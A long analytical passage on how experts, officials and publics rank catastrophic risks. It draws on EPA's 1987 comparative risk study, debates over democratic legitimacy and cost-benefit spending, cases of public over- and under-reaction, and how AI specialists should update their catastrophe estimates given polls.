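The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried ranking threats by expert judgment. In 1986 its managers were enforcing nine major statutes, with more deadlines than they could meet, and no one had systematically compared the problems they were dealing with. About 75 career managers and experts spent nine months comparing them, and the agency published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern, the agency's director of policy analysis, described the exercise that summer in *Priority-Setting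 at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987).

The staff divided the agency's field into 31 problems and formed four groups to rank them, one each for cancer risk, other health risks, ecological harm, and "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility. The groups counted only the risk that remained under existing controls. Morgenstern then compared the results with national polls and with the agency's own effort.

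| Problem | Risk, as staff ranked it | Public concern | EPA effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
| Pesticides | High on most measures, or at least medium on all | Medium | Low |
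| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set priorities that were closer to public opinion than to its own staff's estimates of risk. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later noted the same mismatch and attributed it partly to environmental law. Congress had passed about a dozen statutes with different standards, which left EPA little room to move money toward larger risks.

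Morgenstern did not think the mismatch was necessarily a mistake. Industrial water pollution ranked low partly because the agency had spent years controlling it, and the risk might return if the agency stopped. The staff had also ignored how much it would cost to reduce each risk. Spending on a large risk that nobody can reduce wastes money, although Morgenstern suspected that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem usually achieve a lot.

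The rankings also involved far more guesswork than the staff had expected. They had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The groups had to judge whether those 30 were the worst or just the ones someone had measured. AI specialists have even less evidence, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

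Some of the staff's decisions were about values. They had to decide whether a harm far in the future should count for less than the same harm today, which is also one of the main issues in ranking AI catastrophe. They did not try to weigh the four kinds of risk against each other, and Morgenstern wrote that the agency did not know whether people cared more about birth defects in later generations or stomach illness in this one. They also left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared. An interviewer for EPA Journal (1987) asked Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, about the gap with public opinion. Thomas first said that EPA needed to explain the risks better, then acknowledged that the public gave great weight to the qualities his staff had left out.

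His successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the study. The board's committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers reported in September 1990. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) urged the agency to direct its work, and its budget where it had discretion, toward the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. Reilly presented the report at the National Press Club, and in *Aiming Before We Shoot* (1990) he called for a broad national debate about it. EPA Journal (1991) then devoted an issue to whether Congress and the agency should set priorities by comparative risk. Congress mostly declined to do so, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's bills to make risk ranking a regular duty of the agency did not pass.

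*Worst Things First?* (1994), edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, included critics of expert ranking. The sociologist Robert Bullard argued that environmental protection was unequal and that priorities had to account for who bears the risk. A waste site that adds little to the national cancer rate can still be the most serious hazard in the neighborhood beside it, and many of those neighborhoods were poor and Black. Mary O'Brien, an environmental scientist, objected to ranking problems at all. She wanted officials to compare possible solutions instead, since ranking problems encourages them to give up on the one ranked last.

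By Christiano's standard, the 1987 staff mostly kept to their role, because they estimated harms and left the four lists separate. The 1990 board went further by recommending that EPA attach as much importance to ecological risk as to human health. The board was answering a request from the administrator, and it acknowledged that its policy recommendations went beyond its usual work, but its scientists were still making a choice of aims that toxicology can't settle.

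In 1987 the staff ranked global warming high for ecological and welfare harm, while the public ranked it low. Later events have supported the staff's ranking, and an agency that followed only the polls would have had no reason to look into the problem.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

Researchers who study human extinction have argued among themselves about who should set priorities. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked in the field, criticized what they called its techno-utopian approach, which combines three ideas: that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits, that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, and that the far future matters enormously. They argued that few people hold all three, and that it is undemocratic for such a small and unrepresentative group to define a danger that everyone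 faces.

How researchers define existential risk affects how they rank threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that threatens extinction or would permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. Under this definition, a society that survives in comfort but never develops advanced technology could count as a catastrophe. Toby Ord estimated the odds of a similar loss of potential and put AI far ahead of nuclear war and climate change. If researchers instead ranked dangers by their chance of killing a billion people, nuclear war and pandemics would probably come much closer to AI.

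Cremer and Kemp also feared what governments might do in the name of preventing extinction. Bostrom, for instance, had discussed near-universal surveillance as a possible response if technology let small groups destroy civilization. Cremer and Kemp proposed that researchers separate the study of how extinction could happen from the ethical question of why it would be bad, recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values, and open policy recommendations to democratic deliberation.

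The writer Scott Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that people don't need unusual ethics to care about a disaster that could kill them and everyone they know. Ord rests his case on several moral foundations, including the lives of people alive today and what the living owe to past generations. These arguments answer the charge that concern about extinction depends on a niche philosophy, but not the complaint about definitions, since people who worry only about dying would not count a comfortable, low-technology future as a catastrophe.

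Another reply is that a small, unrepresentative group can still be correct, as the first scientists to warn about carbon dioxide were. Keren goes further and argues that believing in democracy doesn't commit anyone to the research agenda a democratic procedure would select. People also value other things, and voting is not always the best way to get them. The reply works for estimates of probability, but it is weaker when researchers ask a government to adopt their definition of disaster, because they are then helping to choose everyone else's aims.

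People not yet born would suffer from extinction but can't vote, so they might be less protected if citizens had more say over which risks to prioritize. Cremer and Kemp could answer that unborn people haven't chosen philosophers to represent them.

### Spending that citizens could accept

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to avoid the dispute about the far future. Both take seriously longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. But they point out that one popular argument for it, that trillions of future lives are at stake, would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for even a tiny cut in extinction risk. They think it would be wrong for a democratic government to impose such sacrifices, so it should follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as it already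 does for road safety and pollution.

Even this justifies a great deal. Shulman and Thornley describe a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They project that it would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million in 2021. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans:

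- Expected American lives saved: 330 million × 0.001 = 330,000
- Value of those lives: 330,000 × $11.8 million ≈ $3.9 trillion
- Benefit divided by cost: $3.9 trillion ÷ $400 billion ≈ 10

The package would cost each American about $120 a year, and its benefits would cover that cost even if it cut the risk by only about 0.01 percentage points. The calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations, and it does not discount later benefits. Even at a steep discount rate of 7% a year, a life saved at the end of the decade would count for about half as much as one saved now.

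Shulman and Thornley would let governments add only what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. This might cover shelters from which survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Such shelters save few people now but are fairly cheap. Shulman and Thornley expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist government would.

The weak point is the 0.1, which is a projection. A skeptic who puts AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 over a century would put it at about 1 in a million over a decade. Removing that risk completely would save an expected 330 American lives, worth about $4 billion. By the same method, the justified spending on AI then falls to about a hundredth of the package's cost. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the dispute over future people, but its result still depends on the disputed odds of catastrophe.

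### What the theories demand of each party

None of these theories gives researchers a reason to change their estimates. Estlund is concerned with who may rule, so he has no objection to a researcher who believes the odds are 1 in 10 and publishes that figure. Cremer and Kemp ask the most of researchers. It is hard to reject a modest version of their demand, that researchers should state which outcomes they count as catastrophe and show how the ranking changes under other definitions, much as the 1987 staff kept their four lists separate.

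Donors are the least constrained. They make no laws, so Estlund's argument barely applies to them. But Cremer and Kemp's complaint has some force when a few donors fund most of a field and so influence which dangers it studies.

Advocates have wide freedom to persuade. Christiano thinks citizens should defend proposals with whatever reasons they believe are right, even if others don't share their premises, and give opponents a respectful hearing. An advocate may therefore tell voters that their ranking is badly wrong. She would exceed her authority only by helping officials get around the legislature. Christiano also warns that busy citizens rely on mental shortcuts that others can manipulate, so she is not free to mislead them.

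The legitimacy constraint applies to governments, and it limits their choice of aims more than their judgments of fact. If citizens have thought about future generations and give them little weight, Christiano would not let officials quietly give them a lot. He would let officials use more accurate probability estimates than the public's, provided citizens have some way of telling when the experts are wrong. Kitcher would add a duty to find out what informed citizens want, though this constrains officials less in practice because nobody can be sure of the answer. Estlund would require officials to follow lawful procedure strictly but would hardly bind them to polls at all.

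An elected government may rank AI catastrophe well above its place in the polls, as long as it acts through the legislature and can justify the cost by the benefits to people alive today. It may not impose severe hardship on people alive today for the sake of the far future unless they agree to it.

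## Can experts consistently overrule both too much fear and too little?

Much of the writing on expert override concerns publics that were too afraid. Christiansen and Hallsson begin by asking what a democracy should do when people want to restrict something scientists consider safe, or when they are relaxed about something scientists consider very risky. Global warming is one of their examples of too little fear, but they focus on a case in which people want a restriction and experts agree that the danger is small. If AI specialists are right, the public fears AI catastrophe too little. Anyone who applies arguments from the disputes over nuclear power or food to AI should therefore accept that if experts should prevail when people are too frightened, they should also prevail when people are too calm, unless the two situations differ in some way that matters. Likewise, someone who wants Congress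 to act on AI specialists' estimates despite voters' indifference must say whether nuclear engineers should have overruled the towns that refused reactors.

### Too much fear

Coal kills nearly 25 people per terawatt-hour, roughly a year's electricity for 150,000 Europeans, Olano reports in *Chart*, on the news site Canary Media. Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) puts nuclear power at about 0.03 deaths, some 800 times fewer, based on the death tolls from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Researchers dispute Chernobyl's toll because most of the deaths would be cancers that nobody can trace to the accident. But the world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths, a figure some industry critics defend, would come to 0.6 per terawatt-hour, about a fortieth of coal's rate. These figures only partly address the fears of the League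 members of 1978, who worried about an accident worse than any so far.

Christiansen and Hallsson cite a 2015 Pew report in which 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37% of US adults.

Hazardous waste is the case economists have costed in most detail, and it began with a scare. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses it to explain how a whole country can come to fear a small risk. People who know little about a danger take their cue from what others seem to believe, and those with doubts often keep quiet because doubters become unpopular. Every expression of alarm makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, and more people express alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade.

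Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local school board for $1, and a neighborhood grew up around it. After the canal overflowed in 1976, the local paper began reporting residents' fears. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organized her neighbors and kept the story in the news. In 1980 someone leaked a government study, not yet peer-reviewed, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. The *New York Times* put it on the front page before other scientists rejected it as flawed. That year Congress created Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up waste sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

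Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends at Love Canal. But later, in 2011, New York State researchers reported about 40% more premature births than expected among women who had lived there before the evacuation.

Hamilton and Viscusi (1997), in *Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms*, estimated how much Superfund cleanups cost for each cancer case they averted. For 150 sites where EPA had chosen a cleanup in 1991 or 1992, they combined the agency's chemical measurements with data on how many people lived nearby. They expected 731 cancer cases over 30 years if none of the sites were cleaned up. The median cleanup cost $384 million per case averted, while the wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs implied that preventing a death was worth about $5 million.

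The average was much lower, at $3 million per case, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*. But 652 of the 731 cases came from one site, a Westinghouse plant in Sunnyvale, California, and the other 149 sites accounted for 79. All the cleanups together cost $2.2 billion, so cleaning up those 149 sites cost at most $28 million per case on average.

In *The Superfund Debate* (2000), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Katherine Probst objected that these sums count only cancer. At old mines, for instance, the main danger is often lead, which damages the nervous system. She also considered it a value judgment to count cases across a population, which gives little weight to a grave risk borne by three families. Later research supports her first point. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) found that living near a site before its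 cleanup was associated with a 20 to 25% higher risk of birth defects. The public probably overestimated the danger from waste sites, but by less than the cancer figures suggest.

### Too little fear

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, according to EPA's *What are the health effects from exposure to radon?* If Hamilton and Viscusi's sample was typical of all 1,388 Superfund sites, those sites would cause about 225 cancer cases a year, roughly 1% of the number of deaths from radon. Yet *Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing* reports that 82% of US homes have never had a radon test. About one home in 15 has more radon than EPA considers acceptable.

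Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Timmons and Lunn (2023), in *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests*, note that most people don't test even when the test is free. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a study of Spain, points out that radon is natural, slow and nobody's fault. Radon campaigners therefore have no culprit like the chemical company Lois Gibbs could blame.

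Before 2020, most people outside public health paid little attention to pandemics. In 2016 a commission convened by the US National Academy of Medicine put their expected cost at more than $60 billion a year and called for global spending of $4.5 billion a year on preparation, about 65 cents a person. Most governments did little. In January 2020, with the new coronavirus already spreading in Wuhan, the World Economic Forum published its annual expert survey, which ranked infectious disease tenth among global risks by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. The epidemiologists had been right, and a broad panel of experts had been about as complacent as everyone else. AI specialists who disagree with the Forum's panel today can take some encouragement from this, though people remember warnings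 that came true better than those that didn't.

### Kuran and Sunstein's remedy

Kuran and Sunstein want to shield officials from sudden public pressure. They propose a committee of Congress that would rank risks and have a say over spending. They would also give the White House office that reviews regulations more power to set priorities. Outside scientists would review agencies' evidence, anonymously if necessary, so that nobody could punish them for doubting a popular scare. A public website would give the best available estimate for each risk. Officials would still respect people's considered values. For example, the public might reasonably want rules for power plants before rules for bicycles, even if the bicycle rules would save more lives.

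In principle, Kuran and Sunstein's argument covers too little fear as well as too much. They say officials should act on serious problems that citizens overlook, and they mention "unavailability" cascades as a danger. But all three of their case studies are scares: Love Canal, a pesticide on apples, and the loss of a TWA airliner in 1996.

Kuran and Sunstein's model explains false calm just as well. When early reports describe a danger as minor, anyone who sounds the alarm looks foolish. People with worrying information then keep it to themselves, and everyone else takes their silence as reassurance. This may partly explain why AI catastrophe got so little attention before 2023. Cascades may also partly explain why specialists agree with one another, since Kuran and Sunstein note that a cascade can stay within a small group, such as activists who share an aim. An official who learns that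 a belief spread socially still has to look at the evidence for it.

In his review essay *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible law will follow "statistical evidence, not ordinary people". This rule fairly clearly supports spending less on waste dumps, which people fear too much, and more on radon in basements, which they fear too little. There are no statistics on AI catastrophe, so AI specialists' estimates rest on argument and judgment. Someone can therefore accept Sunstein's rule for nuclear power without having to accept those estimates.

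### When officials and experts were wrong

In 1989 a committee of scientists advising the British government concluded that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, was "most unlikely" to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beef burger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal brain disease in humans, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. In 2000 a public inquiry found that ministers had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. That same year, some scientists modeling the epidemic could not rule out 136,000 deaths. Experts had first underestimated the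 risk, then produced a range whose upper end was far too high.

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a different kind of mistake in Cumbria, northwest England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive cesium onto the hills where farmers grazed their sheep. The government banned moving or slaughtering the animals for three weeks because its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. They had assumed the cesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which bind it. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, from which plants keep absorbing cesium, and some farms stayed under restrictions until 2012. Wynne found that scientists also ignored what farmers knew about sheep. In one experiment, they spread a mineral on the ground to absorb cesium and fenced sheep into test plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned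 the experiment.

The farmers were right because they knew the hills and the animals. Members of the public have no comparable experience of AI catastrophe, so the Cumbrian case is a poor argument for adopting their threat ranking. It better supports consulting the engineers and safety testers who would have to carry out AI rules.

Experts have also raised false alarms. In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic after soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a swine flu virus. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralyzing nerve disorder, per 100,000 people vaccinated. Experts had overruled a calm public, and the episode damaged trust in later vaccination campaigns.

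Regulators also use the mental shortcuts that Sunstein attributes to the public. Viscusi and Hamilton, in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, examined EPA's decisions at 130 waste sites and found signs of the availability heuristic and of anchoring, the habit of staying too close to an initial figure. The regulators also did not distinguish between risks to actual residents and risks to people who might one day move in. Handing a decision to experts does not remove such biases, so any system that lets experts overrule the public needs outsiders who can check the experts' work.

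### Does too little fear deserve different treatment?

Some people think experts need less certainty to overrule a calm public than a frightened one, because a government can repeal excessive rules but nobody can undo extinction. Sunstein answers in *Precautions against What?* (2005) that precautions create hazards of their own. The harm from these can also be irreversible. Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the switch, mostly to coal, was killing about 1,100 people a year through air pollution.

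If AI rules delayed by one year medical advances that would save a million lives a year, the delay would lead to a million deaths. To save as many of the eight billion people now alive, on average, the rules would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. A specialist who puts that chance at 1 in 10 would find the rules worthwhile if they removed just one eight-hundredth of the risk. For a skeptic who puts it at 1 in 100,000, the delay would lead to more than 12 times as many deaths as the rules could prevent. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the rules, but the result would still depend on the odds. Irreversibility makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, especially through measures that a later government can drop, such as safety tests. But it is not evidence that the danger is likely enough to justify burdensome measures.

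Another proposed difference is in who a mistake harms, and how. Experts who overrule a town's fear of a reactor expose its residents to a danger they rejected, while experts who overrule a calm public usually impose taxes or delays. Many people think it is worse to endanger someone against their will than to charge them for protection they did not want, which would make overruling the public easier to defend when it fears too little. Radon complicates this argument, because a homeowner who skips the test mostly endangers their own household, and forcing them to test would be paternalistic. AI catastrophe is more like the reactor, since AI companies would be endangering people who never agreed to it. But strict rules also harm people who never agreed to them, such as patients waiting for a drug. Many of the people who expect most from AI live in countries like Nigeria and would have no vote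 on American rules. This difference gives some support to AI rules, provided someone also counts the harm those rules do.

When the public says little about a danger, it is harder to tell whether experts who act on it are overruling anyone. A government that builds a reactor despite protests is refusing a demand, but one that quietly prepares for a pandemic may contradict nobody. Still, budgets and legislative time are limited, so officials who spend them on AI are not spending them on the living costs that voters put first. Silence may also mean that people have heard the warning and decided to live with the risk, as some of those who ignore free radon tests probably have. On AI, the Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards, even if they slowed development, is evidence against reading the low ranking as consent to the risk. It does not show that people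 want those standards ahead of cheaper housing.

The case for letting experts overrule the public is weaker for AI than for nuclear power or genetically modified food, mainly because experts agree less about AI. Nuclear power has decades of accident records, and 88% of scientists gave the same answer on genetically modified food. Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by several orders of magnitude. Christiansen and Hallsson's case for deferring to scientists holds only where scientists agree. Kuran and Sunstein add that where prediction is especially difficult, experts with models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople who realize how little they know.

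Advocates can reply that disagreement also undermines the reassuring experts, because nobody can establish whether the odds are 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000. They can also cite BSE, where British ministers went wrong by treating a tentative judgment as a guarantee. This is a good reply to the claim that weak evidence justifies doing nothing. But it still leaves AI specialists with less authority than nuclear engineers. AI specialists can reasonably ask for research, testing and contingency plans when a risk is disputed, but they would need much firmer agreement to shut down an industry despite public objections.

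### Choosing the convenient poll

Both camps in the AI debate cite the public when it agrees with them. In 2023 the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement asked the world to make extinction risk from AI a global priority, even though 4% of Americans that year picked AI as the likeliest cause of extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The institute released the statement with a poll in which 64% of US adults said that developers should wait until superhuman AI was proven safe or never build it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both statements.

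The two statements are compatible because someone can hold that governments need public permission to allow or forbid a technology, but not to decide how urgently to study its dangers. However, if public opinion changed and 64% wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, anyone holding this position would have to accept that the public had given permission. An advocate who would go back to citing expert estimates in that case was never relying on the public's authority.

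Among opponents, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that hysterical fear and paranoia filled the public conversation about AI. He has also argued that voters sound panicked about AI in polls but reveal what they really think by using it. The inference is weak, because people who want stricter car safety rules also drive. In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has come across in 20 years, and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep people alarmed with mostly imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein themselves thought such campaigns often did good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

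Respondents can approve of a rule without giving up anything for it, so a lobbyist would have some grounds to dismiss the 86% as people agreeing with whatever sounds safe. But if AI's rank of 29th among 39 issues in the Blue Rose poll is a reason for Congress to leave it alone, as the lobbyist might tell a senator, it is also a reason not to spend months on a law that stops states from regulating AI. Andreessen's firm has supported such a law, and voters have hardly been demanding one.

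## Should specialists lower their estimates because the public ranks AI low?

A senator who leaves AI alone because voters rank it 29th need not believe that AI is safe. But a researcher who estimates the odds of catastrophe has to ask whether the ranking is a reason to lower that estimate. It might be, because a small group that disagrees with nearly everyone else is often wrong.

### When disagreement is evidence

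Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as Evidence*, imagines two friends who often eat out together, split the bill equally and each work out the share in their head. When their answers have differed in the past, a calculator has shown each of them to be right about half the time. Tonight one friend gets $43 and the other gets $45. Many people agree that the first friend should now think $45 as likely as $43. Conciliationism is the view that people should respond this way in most disputes with someone equally qualified.

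Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) uses a case about horse racing to defend giving equal weight to the judgment of someone you consider as good a judge as yourself. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of races, never learn the official results, and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them is 70% confident that she saw correctly whenever they disagree, then after enough disagreements she will conclude that her friend has made most of the mistakes and that she is the better judge. Elga calls this conclusion absurd, since all she has learned is that they disagree.

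In both examples, people have the same information, are equally reliable, and reach their answers separately. Poll respondents mostly have much less information about AI catastrophe than specialists do. Elga's view allows for this difference. He thinks people should defer to someone in proportion to how likely they would have expected that person to be right, setting aside their own reasoning about the disputed question. A specialist who has studied the arguments for ten years may expect to be right more often than a respondent who has considered them for a few seconds.

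She has to be careful about her reasons, though. Christensen describes a principle called Independence, which says that people can't use the reasoning under dispute to dismiss an opponent. The friend who got $43 can't say that $45 must be a mistake because the answer is $43. Likewise, a specialist can't use her view that the public ranks AI too low as evidence that the public is unreliable.

In a 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, more Americans picked an asteroid impact than a pandemic as the most likely cause of human extinction. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Respondents who rank asteroids above pandemics are probably not a good guide to the odds of extinction from any cause, including AI. Specialists don't have a proven record of predicting extinction either.

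Some philosophers think that Elga asks for too much deference even between equals. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the difference between someone who assessed the evidence well and someone who assessed it badly. He thinks people should consider the original evidence as well as the disagreement. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that anyone who holds the equal weight view ought to lose confidence in it, because many philosophers reject it. This dispute matters little for a specialist reading a poll, since even someone who holds the equal weight view may give respondents little weight if she has independent grounds to think them less reliable.

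### Whose common sense?

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends a kind of deference that doesn't depend on polls. He advises people to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He chooses these people by signs of good judgment that many others would accept, such as success in science or business, and suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-level education as a rough guide. He says someone with an unusual view should test it by trying to convince such people, though merely beating them in an argument proves little. For example, a brilliant creationist could beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, but this would give the student little reason to change his mind.

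AI risk does better on this test than it did when Beckstead proposed the test, because many such people have since signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. But people can sign a statement that extinction risk deserves priority without thinking the risk is 10%, and the experts surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2026 report still ranked trade conflict and armed conflict first. Elite opinion therefore gives specialists good reason to take AI risk seriously, but somewhat less reason to hold an estimate as high as Toby Ord's 1 in 10.

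Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thinks people should defer less. He argues that they should look at how an institution or market works to judge whether it is likely to get a particular question right. A person should rarely expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. But Yudkowsky thought an outsider could see errors in the Bank of Japan's monetary policy, because the bankers who set it did not lose money when they were wrong.

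By this reasoning, the public's ranking of AI catastrophe deserves little trust. A voter who works out the odds correctly gains almost nothing, because one vote rarely changes policy and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Beckstead agrees that people try harder to be accurate when their mistakes will soon hurt them. But AI specialists also have a weak incentive to be accurate, since they may retire before anyone finds out whether they were right. Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017) that a sloppy critic can always find some reason to dismiss the experts, even physicists on the Higgs boson. "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it," he writes. A specialist who finds a reason to discount every group that disagrees with her is probably making this mistake.

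### How far should the estimate fall?

Suppose a specialist thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe, then learns that the public ranks AI low among threats. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely the public would be to rank AI low if it were on course for catastrophe, compared with if it were not.

Suppose a specialist puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, and the public had an 80% chance of ranking AI low if catastrophe was coming and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what she knew before seeing the ranking, 100 are on course for catastrophe, and the public ranks AI low in 80 of those. It also ranks AI low in 810 of the other 900. That makes 890 worlds with a low ranking, of which 80 are on course for catastrophe, so her estimate falls only from 10% to about 9%.

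Now suppose the public is better at noticing real dangers and would have ranked AI low in only 40 of the 100 catastrophic worlds. The estimate falls to 40 ÷ 850, or about 4.7%, less than half its previous value.

The same assumptions imply that she should raise her estimate if the public ranks AI high. With the first set of numbers, the public ranks AI high in 20 catastrophic worlds and 90 safe ones, so her estimate should rise to 20 ÷ 110, or 18%. With the second set, it should rise to 60 ÷ 150, or 40%.

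| Chance of a low ranking if catastrophe is coming | Chance of a low ranking if it isn't | Estimate after a low ranking | Estimate after a high ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 90% | 9% | 18% |
| 40% | 90% | 4.7% | 40% |

Anyone who wants specialists to halve their estimates because the public ranks AI low should also be willing to see them quadruple those estimates when the public ranks it high. In AXA's 2026 survey, the public ranked "AI and big data" second of 20 risks. Hardly anyone would move from 10% to 40% because of that result, and doing so would be a mistake, since respondents may have been thinking about privacy or jobs. Low rankings have the same defect, so it's hard to see why they should count for so much.

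The true figures are probably closer to 80% and 90%. The 40% figure would be right only if the public ranked real but unprecedented dangers highly more often than not. Before 2020 most people paid little attention to pandemics, and in 1987 Americans were not very concerned about global warming. These examples are not a fair sample, but they show that the public can rank a serious risk low.

The size of the update also depends on what people were ranking. Election polls measure what voters want from Congress, so a low ranking there is almost equally likely in both kinds of world, and the estimate should stay near 10%. When Rethink Priorities asked which threat was most likely to cause extinction, the answers had more to do with the size of the risk. A specialist who had never seen that poll might reasonably lower their estimate a little. But most specialists already knew that the public wasn't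 very worried about AI catastrophe when they made their estimates, so lowering them again would count the same evidence twice.

If ten people had each studied the danger separately, and each supplied evidence as strong as the 80% and 90% in the first case, the specialist's estimate would fall from 10% to about 3%. Fifty such people would bring it down to 0.03%. But most poll respondents have heard about AI from the same news reports and from one another, so even thousands of responses may amount to only a few independent judgments.

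### How the public rates AI on its own

Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 15% from nuclear war and 10% from AI ranks AI second, even though her estimate for AI is as high as Ord's. If everyone in a country thought the same, nobody would pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The Rethink Priorities poll, in which 4% picked AI, therefore doesn't measure what probability anyone assigns to extinction from AI.

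Other questions in the poll come closer to measuring how likely people think extinction is. About 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for the next 50. "Moderately likely" isn't a number, but it presumably means a probability much higher than the 1 in 100,000 a skeptic might give. The most common answer was still "not at all likely", and 72% of respondents worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

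Americans express much more concern now. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, but 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, compared with 33% who were more worried about autonomous AI agents. People's level of concern also doesn't show how likely they think a threat is, since a person can be very concerned about a 1% chance of losing everyone she loves.

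Researchers have also asked the public and AI experts for percentages. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 396 US registered voters and 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Both groups used separate sliders to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms from advanced AI over the next decade or two, ranging from loss of privacy to financial meltdown, terrorist attacks and human extinction.

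Voters thought the harms were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. They also gave higher odds to the three existential scenarios, which were an oppressive world government run by AI, the collapse of civilization, and extinction. Both groups thought these scenarios were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage.

So a specialist who lowers her estimate because few people pick AI as the top extinction threat should also consider raising it because voters think AI catastrophe is likelier than machine-learning researchers do. Neither change should be large. Of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed, 118 responded, and they may have been unusually worried or unusually calm. Before the first question, everyone read a prediction that advanced AI would transform society as it outperformed humans at more and more tasks, and they then considered one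 AI danger after another. People also tend to answer 50% when they have no idea, which inflates estimates of unlikely events.

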